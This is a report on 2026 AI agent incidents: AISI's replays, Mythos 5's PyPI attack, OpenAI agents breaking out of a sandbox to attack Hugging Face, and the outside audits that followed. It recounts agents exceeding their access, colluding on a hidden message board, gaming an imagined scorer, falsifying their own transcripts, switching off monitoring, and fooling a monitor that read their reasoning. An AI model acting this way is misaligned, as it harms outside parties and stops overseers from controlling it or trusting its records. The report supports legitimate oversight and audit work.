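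The one-sided errors are not decisive by themselves, because a model that usually gets such tasks in simulations might lean towards calling a task simulated without any motive. The difference between its answers and its actions is stronger evidence, because a sincere but mistaken belief would not explain why the model kept attacking in situations where it said, when asked, that a real person would suffer. The researchers suggest that its alignment training may work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. They could not test this because they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained it.

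Anthropic found a similar pattern in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. When Anthropic replayed the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous.

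AISI's incident was worse than Anthropic's four in one respect. In AISI's test, an agent offered to collaborate with others, and the agent behind the supply-chain attack edited its activity to look harmless. Anthropic reported that Claude had not tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal its actions in any of the four incidents.

#### Other models

AISI repeated the replay with other models. Six of the seven frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. These were Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the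 runs with attacks included explicit written reasoning about harm.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement came from the model noticing that it might be in an alignment test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it was too aware of the simulation for the results to be meaningful. In separate simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

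All of these experiments were simulations, so a model that called its surroundings simulated was right, and it might behave better when real people are at risk. But Mythos 5 also called its surroundings simulated while it was attacking real people. The researchers therefore recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even when the model says it knows that the setting is simulated.

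### Containing a test without making it useless

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, the institute said that it could now resume most of its evaluation activity. It had completed a first phase of security work with support from the NCSC, and had made the three changes it promised in August:

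- **Internet access:** staff must justify access for each evaluation, and AISI limits what the agents can reach.
- **Monitoring:** a system watches each evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions that are out of scope.
- **Test design:** AISI assumes that a capable model may exceed its instructions and limits the possible damage in advance. It also checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

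Of these changes, limiting internet access reduces realism the most, because real attackers can look things up and download whatever tools they need. Testers can put common tools inside the range beforehand, but they have to guess which ones a model will need. If it fails for lack of a tool, they may underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. Monitoring reduces realism only a little unless it interrupts legitimate steps. Making sure that a task has a solution doesn't reduce realism at all, and it makes the score more meaningful.

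AISI says it aims to preserve the realism its tests need. To measure any loss of realism, it would have to run the same tasks with and without open access, which would bring back the original danger. Scores from before and after the change may therefore not be fully comparable. If the new limits make a difference, the later scores will be too low, so a model that does well under the limits is at least as capable as it appears.

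Containment has a different drawback in tests of a model's behaviour. A simulated internet protects outsiders completely, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave unusually well or badly. AISI could not use its replay to judge GPT-6 Astra for this reason, and its researchers are trying to make the simulations more realistic.

Blocking harmful actions as they happen is a compromise that lets the agent keep some access to real services. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic later reported that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed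 the PyPI attack because it accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated.

#### Australia's guidance

In November 2026 the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, which gives similar advice to any organisation that tests AI for cyber work. It focuses on riskier tests, where agents can run code or use tools, credentials and networks, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, give it few permissions, use short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown.

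AISI's experience supports some of this advice more than other parts. The institute limited how long the agents could continue by shutting down its runs within an hour. Short-lived credentials would probably have made less difference, because the agent behind the supply-chain attack created its own accounts. The guidance's warning against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards is the most relevant to AISI's case, where the obvious remedy would have been to add the missing prohibition. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite an explicit instruction not to, so a prohibition would have reduced the risk but containment would still have been necessary. AISI (2026) now also says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

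The Australian guidance is aimed mainly at the senior leaders who authorise such tests. This is sensible because AISI's most consequential mistake was to keep accepting a risk that it had judged tolerable for weaker models. Technical staff can limit an agent's connections, but someone has to decide when a new model is too capable for the old limits.

### The outside review

The two main investigations of the incident came from organisations with a stake in the result. AISI had designed the test, and Anthropic had developed the model that took most of the unsanctioned actions. Both published their analyses on 23 October, after sharing transcripts and discussing their findings. This cooperation gave a few researchers on each side access to unredacted records, but it also means that the agreement between their findings is not fully independent confirmation.

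AISI said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review. When Järviniemi and colleagues published their findings, AISI was giving METR the transcripts and relevant access. AISI's list of publications in mid-November did not include a completed review. METR has also agreed separately with Anthropic to investigate the company's four earlier incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

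## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

METR had already finished investigating a larger incident at OpenAI by the time AISI gave it the transcripts in October 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. METR's report, written with a scientist from the safety research group Redwood Research, came out on 26 August. It describes the investigation's terms, evidence and weaknesses in enough detail to serve as a worked example of an audit after an incident.

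### The attack

OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software vulnerabilities. It had switched off its cyber classifiers and intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents communicated anyway through an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

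According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached the open internet on 8 July and were running their own code on Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, seen a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents had nothing to gain from the attack, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the flags for their tasks without solving them, and they could have passed by submitting those. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn enough about the scorer to fool it.

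### The terms

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Three days later it promised a review with external advisers and a public technical report, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 29 July, OpenAI agreed terms for a separate investigation by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR.

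The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. This is less of a conflict of interest than a fee would be, because the investigators used the credit to analyse the evidence. But the free access meant they relied on OpenAI for their main tool as well as their data.

The agreement covered seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in July for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the other one, about the benchmark.

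| Question | Answer in brief |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and what were they for? | Almost entirely the internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public |
| What instructions did the agents have? | To solve an ExploitGym task using only one specified vulnerability |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They made contact on 8 July, found login credentials on 10 July and broke in on 11 July |
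| What was their reasoning? | Many recognised that the attack was out of scope but wanted information about the scorer |
| Did they conceal their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people |
| Did they work together? | Yes, on projects involving hundreds of agents |
| Did the benchmark contribute? | Yes, because impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat |

OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that on 26 June a model first gained administrator access to the internal service that later hosted the message board. The investigators had no mandate to check this, and they saw only one transcript from before 6 July. The end date is better supported, because Hugging Face says it cut the agents off on 13 July and the transcripts are consistent with that.

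The agreement excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They were therefore much better placed to explain what the agents did than why OpenAI failed to stop them.

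### Three visits

The original plan was a single two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial copy of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI provided another 200 or so transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of 1.2 million message-board entries. In their first draft, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

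OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August. They tested how complete their evidence was by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them. The investigators had tried to explain the attack from a minority of the relevant activity.

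During a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI gave the investigators 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the earlier set. OpenAI had chosen the earlier set by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in. It chose the new set by searching for any agent that had used the main message board, so the selection depended much less on OpenAI's judgement of what was relevant. In another sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more.

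Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set of about 1,300 transcripts produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The true figure could be slightly lower, because a sample of 100 with one failure can rule out only a share below about 95 per cent. The test also does not cover agents that communicated only elsewhere. The investigators found some messages outside the main board, though there were probably few. Because some transcripts have gaps or end early, they estimate that they could see a little over 90 per cent of the board's activity.

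The extra visits changed the findings substantially. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, so their report would have missed one of its most important results if they had stopped after the two days originally planned. OpenAI deserves some credit for confirming that its first selection of data was inadequate and then providing a better one. But it was free to refuse, and in early August it initially chose to continue with the incomplete data because collecting more would take time.

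### Falsified records

In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, agents had created false entries about what they had done or what had happened as a result. The agents' stated aim was to mislead the automated scorer, and the investigators found no case in which an agent said it was altering a transcript to mislead a person.

All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed at least one known case. The investigators also looked for agents that had erased earlier entries. They found many attempts and no successes, but could not rule out that some had succeeded.

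Auditors can usually rely on a log because the person under investigation did not write it. If an AI agent can alter the log, it becomes partly the agent's own account, and a clean record is weak evidence of good behaviour. Counting the falsified transcripts doesn't solve the problem, because the count includes only falsifications that somebody noticed.

Wijk and colleagues argue, reasonably, that they did not miss anything much worse. If agents had progressed from the crude tests they saw to tampering that leaves no trace, they would expect to have seen some attempts of intermediate quality. This argument is more convincing for the period they studied than for the following week, when agents gained much more control over OpenAI's systems. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained that control, so the agents could have changed old messages before the copy was made.

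An auditor can reduce this risk by comparing an agent's log with records that the agent could not reach. Hugging Face's records helped confirm when the attack ended, and OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions so that investigators could check their reconstructed timeline. The agents' written reasoning was also useful, because they showed little sign of trying to alter it and often described their tampering openly. A model that learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning would be much harder to investigate.

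### Relying on AI agents for the analysis

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Even at a million tokens each, reading all 1,300 transcripts would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of reports.

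These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators did not notice for a while. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators checked samples by hand, but the messages were hard to understand without context and the agents' reports were often confusing. The investigators say they had to defer to the agents "to a substantial extent".

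The AI agents analysing the incident also accepted the attackers' point of view too readily. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the agent analysing the case failed to say plainly that this was deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated how serious it was, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

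All of these analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Checking its work with another company's model would have helped, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

For this reason, some findings are more reliable than others. The number of agents on the message board came mostly from simple text searches, which depend little on a model's judgement. The findings about motives depend on it much more. An AI agent examined 100 attackers that had joined during the busiest hour and reported that 97 wanted information about the scorer, but the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail. Another search found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none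 that had done so. Such a search could easily miss a few cases, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that reporting was very rare.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed in advance that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. It used this right to withhold details of how it trained and used the research model, along with various technical figures. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 passages, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to OpenAI, so the investigators had to paraphrase others.

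The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. This is a useful safeguard. Readers can't see what was removed, but they have the word of someone who has seen it, and a company that insisted on hiding an important finding would risk having that disclosed publicly.

The safeguard works only if the investigators are willing to make such a statement, and their report acknowledges the pressures on them. They changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the drafts. METR also needs good relationships with AI companies to do its work. The investigators write that they were "consciously aware" that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions,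 although they stand by their conclusions.

The investigators deserve credit for disclosing this, but readers can't tell which decisions it affected. The worry is reasonable, because a harsh report could leave the public with no outside investigation next time. However, the same reasoning could justify softening almost any criticism. It would be less persuasive if companies had to admit investigators after a serious incident, since investigators could then be blunt without risking future access.

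### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and had no mandate to check its claims. The report covers much of what their agreement excluded, including warning signs that OpenAI had missed or misunderstood.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents getting forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
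| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | An overloaded internal service failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

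By 19 July, agents had been on the internet for 11 days, and Hugging Face had already announced the break-in. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. The 27 June alert fell within the dates METR examined, but the response to it was out of scope, so readers can't use the outside report to judge whether letting the test continue was a reasonable mistake.

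OpenAI also says that training may have encouraged the behaviour. It found that during one training run the research model increasingly probed its surroundings for unintended tools, and that this sometimes earned a reward. It believes that training agents to cooperate through an official channel also taught them to improvise unofficial ones. These explanations are plausible but rest on OpenAI's own analysis of data that outsiders have not examined.

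OpenAI's figures strongly support the conclusion that very hard tasks contributed to the incident. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Models had produced correct answers to the other 700 tasks, or 78 per cent of the total, although ExploitGym's creators think only 60 to 70 per cent can be solved by the intended method. Their estimate may be too low, or models may have obtained some flags in other ways that OpenAI's scoring did not detect.

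The two reports differ on why the agents attacked, but mainly in emphasis, because many agents had more than one motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, though it also describes the agents' efforts to satisfy the imagined scorer. METR judged that about 60 per cent of the agents it classified were mainly trying to satisfy the scorer, and that about 30 per cent were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts.

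OpenAI's and the investigators' statements about falsified records are harder to reconcile. OpenAI says no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs. Neither report explains the discrepancy, and an auditor with a mandate to check OpenAI's claims could have asked about it before publication.

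Outside investigators should also check OpenAI's claim that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so detecting that incident is weak evidence that they would detect a different one.

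#### CrowdStrike and the missing details

OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings and recommend improvements. CrowdStrike is better qualified than METR to assess a network break-in, but OpenAI retained it to assist the company's outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use partly to keep the work confidential. The public knows about CrowdStrike's work only through OpenAI, which describes it in general terms, so readers can't tell which findings CrowdStrike checked or whether it disagreed with any. The outsiders who published their evidence had agreed not to assess OpenAI's security or its response.

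Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. OpenAI did not respond to a question about this. METR's report says the prompt told agents to use only the specified vulnerability, but not whether it also told them to leave outsiders alone. The exact wording would be useful to anyone designing a similar test, because the testers in AISI's incident had omitted that instruction.

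Forlini also noted that the technical report contained no code and left out the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI had shown at a security conference in August. Hugging Face's report, published on 29 July, included code and evidence from its systems. The missing messages matter less because OpenAI's summary and METR's report both quote some. There is also a good reason to leave out code that could help somebody repeat the attack.

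### California's lawsuit

State governments acted without waiting for the reports. In August, 15 states jointly demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, which legally requires a response.

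On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges the company knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about their safety. In the suit, he calls the resulting danger a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those the court finds unlawful.

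OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified. It cited the technical and independent reports as evidence of its openness. But the suit also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including an October admission that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is legally risky, which would make voluntary investigations harder to arrange.

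The lawsuit could also uncover evidence that the investigators could not obtain. A court can order a company to hand over internal records, and OpenAI would have no right to redact what the court sees. The claim that OpenAI acted knowingly will depend heavily on what its staff understood in May and June, and METR had agreed not to examine the company's response to those early warnings.

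## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company while it trains and uses its models, before anything has gone wrong. METR's investigators, by contrast, arrived at OpenAI more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues for embedded evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo points out that outsiders have mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Such tests could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model behind most of it. They also reveal little about a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model by its own staff.

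In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes their job as observing models during training, following the decisions behind them, checking that the company keeps its safety commitments and reporting incidents. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. By mid-November, both companies had made agreements with evaluators, but on quite different terms.

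### What Anthropic agreed to

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Its six members use company equipment and office space, and their access to internal tools is similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

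METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes examples from the company: customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

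EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls into these categories. The company could therefore stretch a category to cover an embarrassing finding. METR's right to object in public makes this riskier for Anthropic, but readers would have to choose between the two accounts without seeing the finding themselves.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

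Unlike METR, Accenture is paid by Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough that it is unlikely to depend on one client's fees, though the unit that does the work might. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so a finding that discouraged them from using it could cost the company more than the evaluation contract is worth.

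### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each covers a separate subject. Apollo has a team of six working inside the company for four months to test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' controls, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

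METR intends to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that the company's own tests missed. OpenAI chose the subject, but METR can set its own priorities within it. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

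The fourth organisation, Goodfire, studies how models work internally and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. It may be useful to OpenAI, but it is a weak form of outside scrutiny.

Transluce has described its terms in the most detail, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They make a useful comparison with METR's terms at Anthropic:

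| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A few models, selected internal tests, and many records of past runs; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| What the company may redact | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
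| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether each one is justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other limits on publication | No company veto | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's work was due to start in early December and last six weeks. OpenAI has to approve the staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It will report which requests for further access OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

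The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because those models are a large part of the reason for having embedded evaluators. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it found that the model tended to attack other companies' systems, as the research model did in July, it could not tell the public. OpenAI accepted more disclosure in August, when METR published detailed findings about that research model.

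The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive a complete version of Transluce's findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. According to Transluce, the committee is an independent oversight body, so it may act on a finding that outsiders never see, but the public can't check whether it does.

Apollo's terms are also stricter about what it learns from talking to employees. It can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could prevent mistakes, because an employee may be misinformed or speak imprecisely. But it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish evidence that employees might be best placed to provide, including evidence that managers ignored a warning. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain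 how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI can also request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for time to fix problems before publication in its September principles for outside assessors. A delay makes sense for a weakness attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how a model behaves or how managers made a decision.

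Many AI safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's pledge, but considers the four partners credible and their investigations valuable, and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader access.

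### How much of this concerns hacking

Most of the embedded work examines what models do without being told to. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are relevant to attacks like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face. For instance, Apollo could find signs that a training run had rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions. None of the four assessments focuses mainly on criminals using a finished model to break into a network.

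Among Anthropic's arrangements, the one with Accenture comes closest to covering criminal use, because it includes red-teaming and tests of safeguards. METR's arrangement covers incidents, and the separate agreement to investigate Claude's four break-ins connects it directly to cyber risk. SecureBio specialises in biology.

Developers also test hacking ability in other ways. OpenAI, for example, had outside organisations carry out offensive cybersecurity evaluations of GPT-5, and later gave AISI and Irregular access to newer models. This is sensible up to a point, since testing a model's skill doesn't require working inside the company. But an outside tester can't easily learn whether staff dismissed an alert, or whether the safeguards on a model used internally were switched on. For cyber risk, an embedded evaluator could add the most by checking what the company says about these matters.

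### METR's November assessment

METR's work at Anthropic has already tested the reporting terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. The same problem of secret evidence would arise in an assessment of cyber risk.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, computing, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

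Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it acknowledged that, because of the redactions, the public had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

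METR could disclose all this because of rights it describes in its approach to transparency, published on 14 October. It is allowed to say whether a company has redacted anything, and whether any finding depends significantly on what the company removed. The November report includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR found some redactions hard even to describe, because a clear description would have revealed the secret.

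Readers know from METR's disclosure that evidence is missing, but they cannot tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from it. METR said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

#### How the terms have changed

METR's earlier work gave companies more control. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, Anthropic could redact any part or veto the whole review, but did neither.

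Anthropic therefore removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but a great deal from the November assessment, even though it had somewhat more power to remove material from the former. This may reflect how much secret material each drew on. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report and called their review relatively lightweight, while the November assessment drew on a much wider range of secret material. Deeper access gives evaluators a better basis for their conclusions, but it also gives a company more to hide, so the share of evidence that reaches the public may fall as access improves.

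The terms announced in October should limit redaction more, since they replace "any non-public information" with fixed categories. METR started its assessment two months before the announcement, which probably explains why the older rule applied. In November, Anthropic removed important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. None of these clearly fits the example categories Anthropic has given publicly. If a later report contains similar redactions, the new categories are broader than they sound.

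Access can also shrink midway through an assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped this check before METR reached a conclusion, and readers know about it only because METR reported it.

### Whether METR is independent enough

A month before Anthropic announced the new terms, Gyges (2026) answered the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. The essay responded to Amodei, who had named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges makes three main objections.

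The most serious problem, in Gyges's view, is that METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges doubts that METR could meet that standard.

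There are also financial ties. Gyges counts METR's free use of AI companies' models as one, because that access is worth a lot of money. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving, but recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects that the funder meant the money for METR all along, but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

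Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluated models, while Anthropic had thousands. METR also keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows, which gives its staff a reason to avoid conflict with Anthropic even if nobody threatens them.

#### The replies

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on donations, and its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Its funding has grown, and in August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. The RAND grant, if included, makes up about a seventh of that sum.

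These points weaken the financial objection considerably, but they weaken the objection about social ties less, since a person with no shares in a company can still have friends there. METR's disclosures suggest that the problem is real. During the November assessment, one team member had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. An accounting firm would normally have taken the person off the audit.

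METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than either side's criteria. It disclosed the redactions and also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published this. But the disagreement was fairly mild. METR has not yet published a finding that would clearly require Anthropic to withdraw a product or stop a training run, and only a case like that would fully test METR's independence.

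Six people with good access could find out whether Anthropic kept a particular promise, but they would be much less likely to notice a problem that nobody had thought to ask about. They can't watch everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents do. Auditors rarely check every transaction anyway, and instead pick questions, take samples and follow up what looks wrong. METR also has work at OpenAI, so hiring enough experienced people may be harder than raising the money.

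Anthropic can end METR's access, and nobody has a good answer to this objection. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, and its investigators had expressed a similar worry after their work at OpenAI. Expelling METR would embarrass Anthropic, especially after its public commitment, but that may not be enough to protect an evaluator whose report threatens a major release. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

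### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has continued to compare METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Both groups work inside an organisation for long periods, see its internal records and talk to its staff, which helps them understand how it works and notice changes.

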